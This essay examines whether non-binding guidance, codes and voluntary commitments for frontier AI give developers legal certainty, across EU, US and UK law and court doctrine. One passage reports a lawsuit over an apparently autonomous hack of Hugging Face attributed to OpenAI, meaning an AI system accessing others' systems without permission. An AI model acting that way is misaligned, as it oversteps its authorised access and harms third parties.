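# Non-binding guidance for frontier AI before legislation: does it give certainty or shift risk?

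## What interim guidance is and what certainty would mean

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few governments have a statute written for these models, and those that pass one must wait for it to take effect. Until then, officials publish guidelines, codes of practice, frameworks and lists of promises that no company has a legal duty to follow. Lawyers call these documents soft law, and they make up most of what exists. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China, and found only 22 percent of them in binding law. Definitions, which a company needs in order to know whether a rule applies to it, appeared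 mostly in guidance and strategy papers.

Interim guidance is guidance an authority issues before a statute passes or can be enforced. Its appeal is certainty, because developers learn what the authority expects and the authority's staff learn what to ask for. But it can also shift risk to a company that follows it in good faith, which bears the consequences if a court, a later government or a later statute contradicts the guidance. Which happens depends a good deal on the type of document and the law behind it, and public debate tends to use the same few words for very different documents.

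### The instruments

Guidance in the strict sense is a public statement of how an authority reads the law or means to use its discretion. It creates no legal duties of its own. One example is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" (its word for the developer) of a general-purpose model. The guidelines deal with three questions that the Commission had listed in advance: when a model counts as general-purpose, when it also carries "systemic risk" (a danger of large-scale harm), and who its provider is. Their aim is "to provide legal certainty", according to the Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), but they are also "not legally binding", according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This raises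 the question of how a non-binding text can provide legal certainty.

A legislative rule is a regulation that an agency makes under powers from a statute, and it binds both the public and the agency. The clearest example for frontier AI is a fallback power in the AI Act, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Commission may set common rules by "implementing act" if a code of practice is not ready in time, or if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, finds the code inadequate. US agencies have no comparable power because Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that could grant it.

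A code of practice is a written set of measures that companies may adopt to show that they meet a legal duty. Article 55(2) of the Act (Mishcon de Reya's text) allows providers of systemic-risk models to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The duty comes from the Act, not the code, and a provider may prove compliance some other way. Tech Policy Press reported that Meta has not signed the EU's code.

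A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often negotiated with a government. It rests on no underlying legal duty, and breaking it carries no penalty. In the White House's July 2023 text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their new models to find faults. They intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

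Last, a safe harbour is a legal promise that anyone who does a stated thing will not be liable. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is the "presumption of conformity" in Article 55(2), which a provider gets by meeting a harmonised standard, but only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. This is less than immunity because a presumption changes who has to prove what and can still be rebutted. It also applies only to duties under the Act, not to a lawsuit by an injured person. Signing the code gives a provider even less protection, since the Act attaches the presumption to standards and not to codes.

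### Three legal situations

People say that frontier AI is "unregulated" when they might mean any of three things.

At the US federal level there is no frontier AI statute at all. The main document is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under it, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before sharing them with other partners, and section 3(c) forbids anyone to read the section as authority for a licence or permit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models and has no power to regulate, likewise works by agreement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, lists its agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and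 xAI. Officials in this position have no statutory text to interpret. They can tell a company what they would like, but not what a frontier AI law requires, because there isn't one. (The states are another matter: California and New York have passed frontier AI laws, and Illinois has approved one.)

In the EU, providers of new general-purpose models had legal duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, providers had to notify the Commission of their most advanced models and to assess and reduce systemic risks, while the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission can now demand information and access to a model, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide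 annual turnover. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on the planned date. Models already on the market before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply. Guidance issued after legal duties apply but before enforcement begins interprets law that already binds. A company that ignored such guidance in early 2026 ran no immediate risk of a fine, but it was breaking the law if the guidance was right.

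Older general law also applies, whether or not anybody has legislated on AI. Consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, negligence law makes people liable for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and computer misuse law forbids accessing other people's systems without permission. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a California class action against OpenAI, brought under the state's computer access statute, over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence. Duball also reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots.

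Existing law can also make a safety promise risky to keep. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, AI companies have asked Washington for antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development, and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts their sincerity. Whatever their motives, the request makes sense only if the companies think an agreement between rivals to limit development, even for safety, might be illegal, a risk that non-binding guidance cannot remove.

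### Why governments publish guidance, and the case against it

The obvious reason to issue guidance before legislation is speed. According to CSIS, the White House began to consider some form of pre-release review after Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Trump signed the order less than two months later and gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. By contrast, the EU enacted the AI Act in June 2024 and could first enforce its rules for general-purpose models 26 months later. Amending a statute is slow too. The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package that simplifies the Act, in November 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The resulting law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026),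 is dated 8 July 2026.

Governments also know too little to write firm rules, and some admit it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices, came with a warning that some "may ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable". It would be odd to make such a list compulsory. Definitions can also become outdated quickly. The 2023 White House commitments covered models more powerful than any then released, and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as models they had to exceed. That definition now covers many models well behind the frontier.

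Legislatures also get stuck. Congress debated a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it, as CSIS notes, so it has neither regulated frontier AI nor stopped the states from doing so. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's proposals, and he called consensus "elusive". Deadlock is a weaker excuse, though, when the government does not want a statute. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, although the White House published recommendations in March for a light federal law that would override state ones.

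The opposing worry is that officials make rules through guidance without accountability. In ordinary rule-making, a legislature votes on the powers, the public usually sees a draft, and a court can review the result. The June 2026 order has few of these checks. The Director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the early-access review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" that it builds. The concern is practical bindingness, meaning pressure to comply so strong that calling the framework voluntary makes little difference. A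 secret threshold with a penalty attached would conflict with the rule of fair notice, under which nobody may be punished for breaking a requirement they could not have known. But the order carries no penalty for staying out of the framework, so a developer who feels coerced has little to challenge in court.

Other critics think that such documents demand too little. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Nobody announced a way to enforce it. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called big tech's attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure" in ABC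 News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The law firms made the opposite complaint, but they and Khan can both be right, because officials can gain leverage that no court reviews even when nobody can enforce the promises made to the public.

The table lists the main instruments from July 2023 to September 2026, with the binding ones included for comparison. It includes Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI safety (Federal Register, 2023), which the Trump administration revoked on its first day in office (Mondaq, 2026).

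| Date | Instrument | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House AI commitments | Voluntary commitment | White House |
| October 2023 | UK *Emerging processes* paper | Information, no policy force | UK government |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Order to agencies; revoked January 2025 | Federal Register |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary commitment | CSIS |
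| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Statute | CSIS |
| July 2025 | EU code for general-purpose AI | Code of practice | European Commission |
| July 2025 | EU guidelines for providers | Guidance | European Commission |
| September 2025 | California S.B. 53 | State statute | CSIS |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | State statute | CSIS |
| December 2025 | US order against state AI laws | Order to agencies | CSIS |
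| 2 June 2026 | US order on frontier models | Voluntary framework | White House |
| 12 June 2026 | US directive on Mythos and Fable | Binding export control | CSIS |
| 8 July 2026 | EU Digital Omnibus on AI | Statute amending the AI Act | Official Journal of the European Union |
| 2 August 2026 | EU powers over general-purpose AI | Start of enforcement | European Commission |
| 29 September 2026 | US Joint Commitment | Voluntary commitment | Duball |

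### Four tests of certainty

"Certainty" is a loose word for what a company or a regulator might want from these documents. It covers four separate questions, and a document can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Does the guidance predict what the authority will do?
2. Does it bind the authority?
3. Does it bind courts and private claimants?
4. Does it survive a change of government or a new statute?

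Guidance can make official decisions more predictable without being legally binding. Before spending money on a model, a developer wants to know whether officials will treat it as covered and what evidence will satisfy them. Good guidance also helps an enforcer's staff treat similar cases alike and helps companies bring the right documents. The Commission offered some of this predictability when it described dialogue as its "first tool of choice" even after August 2026. But a developer can know how an authority reads the law and still not know what it will do. Lawfare cites a report by the group Pour Demain which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its coming work, and an understaffed office may not enforce even a clear rule. Authorities can also intervene unexpectedly. Ten days after Trump's June order, which does not mention export controls, the federal government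 blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen, according to CSIS.

If an authority changes its mind, can a developer hold it to what it published? Lawyers treat this as a question of reliance, which covers acting on what an authority has said and any legal protection for having done so. An enforcer that is free to depart from its own guidance can respond to a new danger, but the more freely it departs, the less reason anyone has to follow the guidance. Under Section 5(c), the June order does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that a party could enforce against the United States. The UK government told readers of its 2023 paper to take their own legal advice before adopting any AI safety policy.

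Courts and private claimants did not write the guidance, so a developer needs to know whether following it would count as a defence against a claimant, or at least as evidence of reasonable care. The claimants in the Hugging Face suit, for example, are suing under a computer access statute, and a promise to the White House does not stop them from doing so. They might even quote such a promise against the company that made it. An enforcer is concerned with deference, the weight that a court gives to an agency's reading of the law. If the judge gives it none and reads the statute differently, a case built on the agency's reading can fail.

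Biden's Executive Order 14110 survived less than fifteen months. A developer that builds a testing programme around one administration's wishes may find that the next administration doesn't want it. For enforcers, investigations take years and can outlast the policy that started them. A new statute can also make it unclear whether earlier guidance still applies. The 2023 commitments were to run until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" arrived, and the text doesn't specify whether a California law would count. Statutes can change too. The EU amended the AI Act less than a month before enforcement of the general-purpose rules began, though according to Lawfare, the Commission's proposed delay for high-risk AI systems did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. That amendment took about eight months and needed the approval of the European Parliament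 and the Council of member governments, whereas revoking Biden's order took only a signature.

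## Court doctrine: when guidance is lawful and what weight it carries

US federal agencies can issue and withdraw guidance quickly because the law lets them skip the procedure that makes regulations slow. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), an agency that wants to make a legislative rule must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice, a process called notice and comment. Section 553(b)(A) exempts two kinds of guidance. "Interpretative rules" give an agency's reading of existing law, and "general statements of policy" announce, for instance, which violations its inspectors will look for first.

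In exchange, the agency's guidance has no legal force. To punish a company that ignored it, the agency has to prove in each case that a statute or regulation already forbade what the company did. Much of the litigation concerns agencies that skipped the procedure and then acted as though they had gone through it.

### Rules disguised as guidance

In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to agencies, took a strict approach to agency guidance. Large polluters need permits under the Clean Air Act, and state officials issue most of them. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulation required permits to include periodic monitoring of emissions where the underlying standard had none. In 1998 the EPA published guidance, without notice and comment, that also required state officials to check whether existing tests were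 good enough and add to them if they weren't. Power companies and trade associations for the chemical and petroleum industries sued.

The EPA pointed to the document's last paragraph, which described the policies as "intended solely as guidance". The judges treated this as boilerplate. The rest of the document read like a set of orders, and the EPA had given the states good reason to think its position was settled. The court held that guidance is binding "for all practical purposes" if an agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads people to believe that the agency will reject their permits unless they comply. By that standard, the EPA had rewritten its own regulation, and the judges set aside the whole document.

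Fourteen years later, in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the same court heard a similar complaint about the same agency and reached the opposite result. The EPA had issued guidance on permits for surface coal mines in Appalachia, recommending limits on how salty the streams below a mine could become. A trial judge struck the guidance down, but Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court, reversed that decision. He considered how the EPA had described and used the document, but gave most weight to its actual legal effect. State officials were free to ignore the recommendations, and the EPA could not penalise a mine for departing from them. He accepted that companies might feel pressure to comply because the "writing is on the wall", but did not consider that pressure a legal obligation. Companies would have to wait until they were refused a permit and then challenge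 the refusal.

Both decisions remain good law, and Kavanaugh acknowledged that the line between guidance and rules is hard to draw. The difference between the decisions matters most to a company that would rather comply than fight. Under the 2000 approach, the company can challenge guidance early by showing how officials use it, but under the 2014 approach it must wait for an adverse decision, which it will never receive if it does what officials want.

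Winning such a case doesn't produce certainty either. The court throws out the guidance, and everyone goes back to the vague text it was supposed to explain. A company that has already spent money following the guidance doesn't recover that money.

The legal scholar Robert Anthony set out the critics' case in a 1992 article in the *Duke Law Journal*. He argued that agencies were using manuals, memoranda and policy statements to bind the public, and that companies went along because they needed an approval or could not afford to challenge them in court. He wanted agencies to use notice and comment whenever they meant a document to bind or led people reasonably to believe that it did. He was more lenient about genuine interpretations than about policy statements, because an interpretation explains a duty that the statute itself imposes.

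In *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, Zinberg (2024) goes further and calls for public comment on important guidance, central review by the White House budget office and searchable databases. President Trump ordered agencies to adopt procedures for guidance in 2019, and thirty-two departments and agencies did so. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office. The Food and Drug Administration still has its guidance procedures, which Congress wrote into statute in 1997.

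Ronald Levin defended the exemption in *Rulemaking and the Guidance Exemption* (2018). If courts make guidance hard to issue, agencies will issue less of it, but their staff will still hold views about the law and apply them. Companies would then learn those views one enforcement case at a time. Guidance is supposed to influence people, so if courts struck it down for doing so, they would strike down the most useful documents first. On this view, companies are better protected by a fair chance to argue for a different approach when the agency applies its guidance to them.

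Anthony and Levin disagree partly about how free companies are to ignore guidance in practice, a factual question that Nicholas Parrillo's interviews with officials and industry lawyers address. Both also had in mind agencies with statutes to enforce, so neither argument fully applies to frontier AI in the United States, where no frontier AI law lets federal officials issue permits or bring cases. Without such a law, Levin's warning about surprise enforcement is much weaker. So is Anthony's worry about withheld approvals, unless officials use some other power as leverage, such as the export controls they applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

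### From Skidmore to Loper Bright

If guidance is lawful and an agency relies on it in court, how much weight should the judge give the agency's reading of the statute?

The oldest test still in use for how much weight guidance carries comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Firemen at a packing plant wanted overtime pay for the hours they spent on call, and the Labor Department had published its views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that judges don't have to follow such views but may learn from them. The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is, whether it has been consistent, and anything else that gives its view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control" (Jacobi and Mickel, 2025, *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*).

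*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave agencies much more deference. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If the statute was ambiguous or silent, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the court would not have chosen itself.

*United States v. Mead* (2001) then limited *Chevron*. The Customs Service had used a ruling letter, which any of 46 port offices could issue, to move Mead's day planners out of a duty-free category. The Supreme Court held that an agency qualified for *Chevron* deference only if Congress had given it power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power. Policy statements, manuals and enforcement guidelines usually failed this test, so courts reviewed them under *Skidmore* instead.

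Guidance often interprets an agency's own regulations. Under an older doctrine, judges accepted these interpretations unless they were plainly wrong. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court kept the doctrine but added conditions. A judge must first try every ordinary tool of interpretation and find the regulation genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect considered judgment, which rules out a position adopted for the lawsuit or one that takes people by surprise.

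*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three. Because section 706 of the APA requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law", the majority concluded that judges must find the single best reading of a statute themselves. They may still treat an agency's view with "respect", especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has held to it since. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* still stand. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term, and judges then check only that the agency has stayed within its limits.

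So *Loper Bright* weakened guidance less than regulations, because most guidance had not qualified for *Chevron* deference since 2001. Guidance may still lose its remaining deference, under *Skidmore*. In *Against Deferential Skidmore*, McGinnis and Pillari (2026) distinguish "educational" *Skidmore*, under which a judge credits an agency's view only as far as its reasons persuade, as with anyone else's argument, from "deferential" *Skidmore*, under which the judge adds some weight because the view comes from an agency. They argue that the deferential version is unlawful because Section 706 leaves legal questions to judges without qualification. They add that agency experts can explain technical matters to a court just as they do to their own superiors, and that the government is usually a party to the case, so extra weight for its expertise gives it an advantage its opponent cannot have.

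Most scholars, as McGinnis and Pillari acknowledge, think the deferential version of *Skidmore* survived. The courts of appeals are divided. The Ninth Circuit has said that deference can range from "great respect to near indifference", and the Fourth Circuit sent a case back because the trial judge had not considered *Skidmore*. The Fifth Circuit doubts that the doctrine has any effect, because an agency's reading needs no deference if it is the best one and deserves none if it isn't. Jacobi and Mickel also cite a Sixth Circuit decision that judges have no duty to consider the agency's view.

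According to McGinnis and Pillari, *Skidmore* began as a doctrine for wage-and-hour law, where employers needed to rely on the Labor Department's rules to avoid paying twice for a mistake. If so, the doctrine was originally meant to protect people who followed official advice, and expertise became its main justification only later. They also think that nobody can reasonably rely on the modern doctrine because judges apply it so unpredictably. That seems right for companies, because a lawyer can estimate whether an agency's reasoning is good, but not how much extra weight a particular judge will give it.

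### What lower courts have done since 2024

The studies so far are small and count different things. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) covers the first six months after the decision, when lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time but upheld other agency actions in more than 60 percent of cases. Craig thinks many of those rules would have been struck down anyway. Jacobi and Mickel reviewed thirty federal cases up to January 2025 that discussed *Skidmore* in substance. In twenty-two of them, or 73 percent, the court gave the agency's reading weight and upheld it.

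That 73 percent probably overstates how much *Skidmore* helps agencies, because judges who already agree with an agency have good reason to cite it. One of the twenty-two is *Mayfield v. Department of Labor*, the Fifth Circuit decision that McGinnis and Pillari use to show a court dismissing *Skidmore*. The judges doubted that *Skidmore* had any role and remarked that if it had any effect, it applied in that case. Jacobi and Mickel could fairly count this as a win for the agency, but deference probably did not decide the case.

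*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) provides a better test because it also includes cases in which judges did not use *Skidmore*. It sorts 91 lower-court decisions from the first fourteen months by how the court reached its answer. A "win" means the judge agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the agency lost for another reason.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
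|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* decision still controlled | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Best reading, with *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Best reading, without *Skidmore* factors | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Agencies did no better when judges considered the *Skidmore* factors. With only fifteen cases, one more win would have moved the rate by about seven points, so the sample could be too small to show a modest effect. Some judges also used the factors against the agency, usually because it had changed its position. The large differences in the table come from the statute. Agencies nearly always won when Congress had given them discretion and usually lost when the judge thought the statute's wording was clear.

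The overall rate of 57 percent is well below the 77 percent that Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found under *Chevron*, and close to the 56 percent they found under *Skidmore* for 2003 to 2013. None of these studies isolates guidance, and companies rarely litigate over guidance they are content to follow. Still, an enforcer whose case depends on a contested reading should expect roughly even odds unless Congress has clearly left the question to the agency.

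### Guidance with no statute behind it

Under all of these doctrines, a judge compares an agency's interpretation with a legal text. There is no federal frontier AI statute, so CAISI's guidelines on, for example, testing a model's ability to help with cyberattacks give a court no statutory interpretation to defer to. But when the Federal Trade Commission explains what it considers a deceptive claim about an AI product, it is interpreting an existing law against deception, and *Skidmore* can apply.

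Guidance without a statute behind it can at most serve as evidence of good practice. Someone suing a developer for negligence might use CAISI's guidelines to show what a careful company would have done. The developer might use the same guidelines to show that it took care, but following them does not give it a defence as a matter of law. Either side can answer with evidence that better methods exist.

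CAISI would also gain little from a notice-and-comment process, since that procedure lets an agency use rule-making power that Congress has given it, and CAISI has none. Its guidance might carry more weight if Congress later copied its definitions into a statute, because courts could then look at how people used the terms. Otherwise, guidance issued years before a statute is poor evidence of what the statute means. Under *Loper Bright*, courts especially respect interpretations that were issued around the time of enactment and have remained consistent, but federal AI policy has changed from one president to the next.

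A developer that objects to the White House order of June 2026 cannot use the APA to challenge the order itself, whether for lack of notice and comment or for poor reasoning, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Act. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department are agencies, so a company could challenge a final action that either took to carry out the order. But under *National Mining*, a request that the company may refuse is unlikely to count as final action, and if an official quietly urges a developer to delay a release, there may be nothing for a court to review.

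The APA also has a rule against secret law, even for documents exempt from notice and comment. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), agencies must publish their general policies and interpretations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If an agency fails to publish one, it may not use it against anyone who lacked "actual and timely notice" of its terms. A similar rule in 552(a)(2) covers staff manuals and other policies that agencies must at least make available to the public.

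The publication rule only partly protects developers from the unpublished framework that agencies have built under the June order. Section 552(b)(1) exempts properly classified national security information from the rule, and the order's tests for covered models are classified. An agency can also satisfy the rule by telling a company directly. A developer whose staff were briefed on the criteria therefore probably can't complain that nobody published them, although a smaller competitor that was not briefed still could.

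### What enforcers may do with guidance

The Justice Department represents the federal government in most court cases, so its policy determines how often guidance is used against defendants. That policy has changed with each administration since 2017. In November 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions forbade the department to issue guidance meant to bind the public. In January 2018 Associate Attorney General Rachel Brand told the department's lawyers not to use civil enforcement to turn other agencies' guidance into binding rules. Brand said in the Department of Justice announcement that guidance can educate people about existing law but "should not be used as a substitute for rulemaking". According to Morgan (2019), in *DOJ Formalizes Previous Directives Regarding Limiting Use of Guidance Documents*, the department added both policies to its internal manual in December 2018 and applied the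 limits to criminal cases too.

Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew the two memos in July 2021, calling Brand's limits "overly restrictive", according to PubKGroup, a news service for government contractors. But he accepted, quoting *Kisor*, that guidance can never by itself be the basis for an enforcement action, according to an earlier PubKGroup report. The practical dispute was over how freely government lawyers could use guidance as evidence.

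In January 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) issued a final rule that confirmed the removal of its older regulations on guidance and named Garland's memo as the governing policy. The Federal Register scheduled the rule for 21 January, the day after President Trump took office. Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded Garland's 2021 memo on 5 February. Despite its title, her own memo, the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), asked for a report within 30 days but did not expressly restore the earlier limits. Foley & Lardner's *Renewed Prohibition on Use of Sub-Regulatory Guidance* (2025) therefore described the Sessions memo as "tacitly" revived. For a time, companies were uncertain which policy on guidance applied.

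The current version, marked as updated in September 2026, is clearer. Under the Department of Justice's *Limitations on Issuance and Use of Guidance Documents*, government lawyers must base every case on a statute or regulation and may not treat failure to follow guidance as a violation in itself. They may still use guidance as evidence in several ways, three of which could matter for AI companies.

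- **Knowledge of the law.** If guidance describes a legal duty, the department may use a company's awareness of it to show that the company knew about the duty. It may not treat that awareness as an admission that the guidance was right.
- **Professional standards.** The department's example is a doctor who prescribes more opioids than a federal health agency recommends. The recommendations are voluntary, but prosecutors may offer the excess as evidence that the prescriptions had no legitimate medical purpose. The doctor may answer with other evidence of good practice.
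- **False claims of compliance.** A company that lies to investors about following guidance can face a fraud case, and a contractor can be liable if its contract requires compliance. The contract or the lie creates the liability, and the guidance shows what the company promised.

The last of these could reach frontier developers, because they make public promises about safety, raise money from investors and sell to the government. Under this policy, a company may be in serious trouble if it claims to follow a voluntary testing standard and doesn't, but it has little to fear if it openly ignores the standard.

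Vela, in *DOJ Policy Creates New Defense For Physicians, Health Cos*, thinks the revised policy may give healthcare companies a stronger basis for challenging some enforcement theories, because it makes clear that Medicare guidance is not law. That is plausible, but the same policy allows prosecutors to use Medicare manuals as evidence of whether a treatment was "reasonable and necessary", which is often the whole dispute. Defendants also can't count on the policy lasting. Bondi added a footnote to her 2025 memo stating that the memo creates no enforceable right against the United States, so defendants can't hold the department to its promise not to treat guidance as binding.

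### The European Union and Britain

European judges must pay more attention to soft law than American ones. In *Grimaldi* (1989), an Italian who had worked in Belgium wanted compensation for a hand condition that was missing from the Belgian list of occupational diseases. The European Commission had recommended that member states compensate workers for a wider range of diseases. The Court of Justice held that a recommendation creates no enforceable rights, but that national courts must take it into consideration, especially when it helps to explain national or EU law. A Belgian judge could therefore reject the Commission's view but had to consider it first, whereas an American judge in the Sixth Circuit can apparently ignore non-binding guidance.

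Challenging soft law directly is difficult. Belgium tried to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling, but in *Belgium v Commission* (2018) the Court refused to hear the case because the text was not binding in its wording, content or purpose. Advocate General Michal Bobek, one of the Court's advisers, had urged it to consider whether such documents change people's behaviour. The judges considered only legal effect, much as Kavanaugh had four years earlier.

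Non-binding EU guidelines can still be challenged through national courts. In *FBF v ACPR* (2021), a French banking federation sued in the French courts after the French banking regulator announced that it would follow guidelines from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency. The Court of Justice held that the federation could not have asked the EU courts to annul the guidelines, since they did not bind, but that a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid. It then reviewed the guidelines and found that the Authority had not exceeded its powers.

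This route may be of limited use to frontier AI providers. The French banks could sue at home because a national regulator had adopted the guidelines, whereas the Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A provider that disagrees with the Commission's 2025 guidelines will therefore usually have to wait for a decision against it, such as a fine, and challenge that in the EU courts. Those courts can cancel or reduce the fine, and the guidelines do not bind them. A national judge is more likely to consider the guidelines in a private lawsuit. They are not formally a "recommendation", but the judge would probably give them the same consideration under *Grimaldi*. Even so, the provider is better placed than its American counterpart, because a court can test the guidance against a statute.

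In Britain, the weight of guidance depends largely on whether Parliament provided for it. *Munjaz* (2005) concerned a code of practice under the Mental Health Act on keeping psychiatric patients in seclusion. Ashworth, a high-security hospital, had doctors review long seclusions less often than the code recommended. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by three to two that the code was guidance rather than instruction, but that a hospital needed "cogent reasons" to depart from it. Ashworth had such reasons, because its patients were unusually dangerous and the code was not written mainly with such hospitals in mind. The UK government's 2023 catalogue of AI safety practices had no statute behind it and applied to private companies, so a developer needed no reasons to depart from it.

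British courts will strike down guidance that misstates the law only in narrow circumstances. In *A v Home Secretary* (2021), a man with convictions for sexual offences against children argued that guidance on when police may disclose such a record to members of the public should have made clearer when officers must first hear from the person concerned. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. Guidance is unlawful if it directs people to break the law, or if it purports to be a full account of the law and gets it wrong in a way that will lead them to break it. Officials have no general duty to clear up every uncertainty, and guidance is not unlawful just because some people may misunderstand it. A ministry that wants to stay out of court is therefore safer issuing vague guidance, even though developers want precise guidance.

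## Court doctrine: who bears the loss when guidance fails

If a developer closely follows an official testing guideline, releases a model, and later faces a fine or lawsuit over conduct the guideline appeared to allow, it can try several defences. Courts developed most of them in disputes over matters such as Medicare payments, junk faxes and flavoured vapes. These defences protect people who trusted the government less than one might expect.

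### Holding the government to its word

In a private dispute, the doctrine of estoppel lets a court stop someone from going back on a statement if another person reasonably relied on it and would suffer as a result. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a non-profit home-care provider tried to use estoppel against the federal government. The provider had repeatedly asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare claims whether it could bill Medicare for staff whose wages a federal job-training grant already paid. The insurer's manager wrongly said yes, and the government demanded $71,480 back. The Supreme Court sided with the government because the provider had lost only money it should never have received and had relied on oral advice from a contractor with no power to decide policy. The justices also expected anyone who deals with the government to know the law.

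In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Court came close to ruling out estoppel against the government but declined to do so in every case. Charles Richmond, a former welder for the Navy, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him out-of-date information, so he took extra work as a school bus driver and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. The Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress provides, so the Court held that bad advice could not entitle him to money that a statute denied him. It also noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

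A developer that wants to avoid a fine isn't asking for money from the Treasury, so *Richmond* does not quite rule out its claim. *Heckler* is the bigger obstacle. A judge would ask who gave the assurance and whether that official had authority over the question. CAISI, for example, has no authority over computer misuse law.

Courts are more willing to protect criminal defendants who relied on official guidance. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), prosecutors charged a company with discharging waste into a river without a permit. For years the Army Corps of Engineers had read the statute as covering only waste that got in the way of ships. The Supreme Court read the statute more broadly, but held that the company should have had a chance to prove that the Corps had misled it. Later courts have generally wanted a clear assurance from an official responsible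 for the law in question. General encouragement to test models for hacking ability would probably not be enough, and a federal official's assurance is unlikely to stop a state prosecutor.

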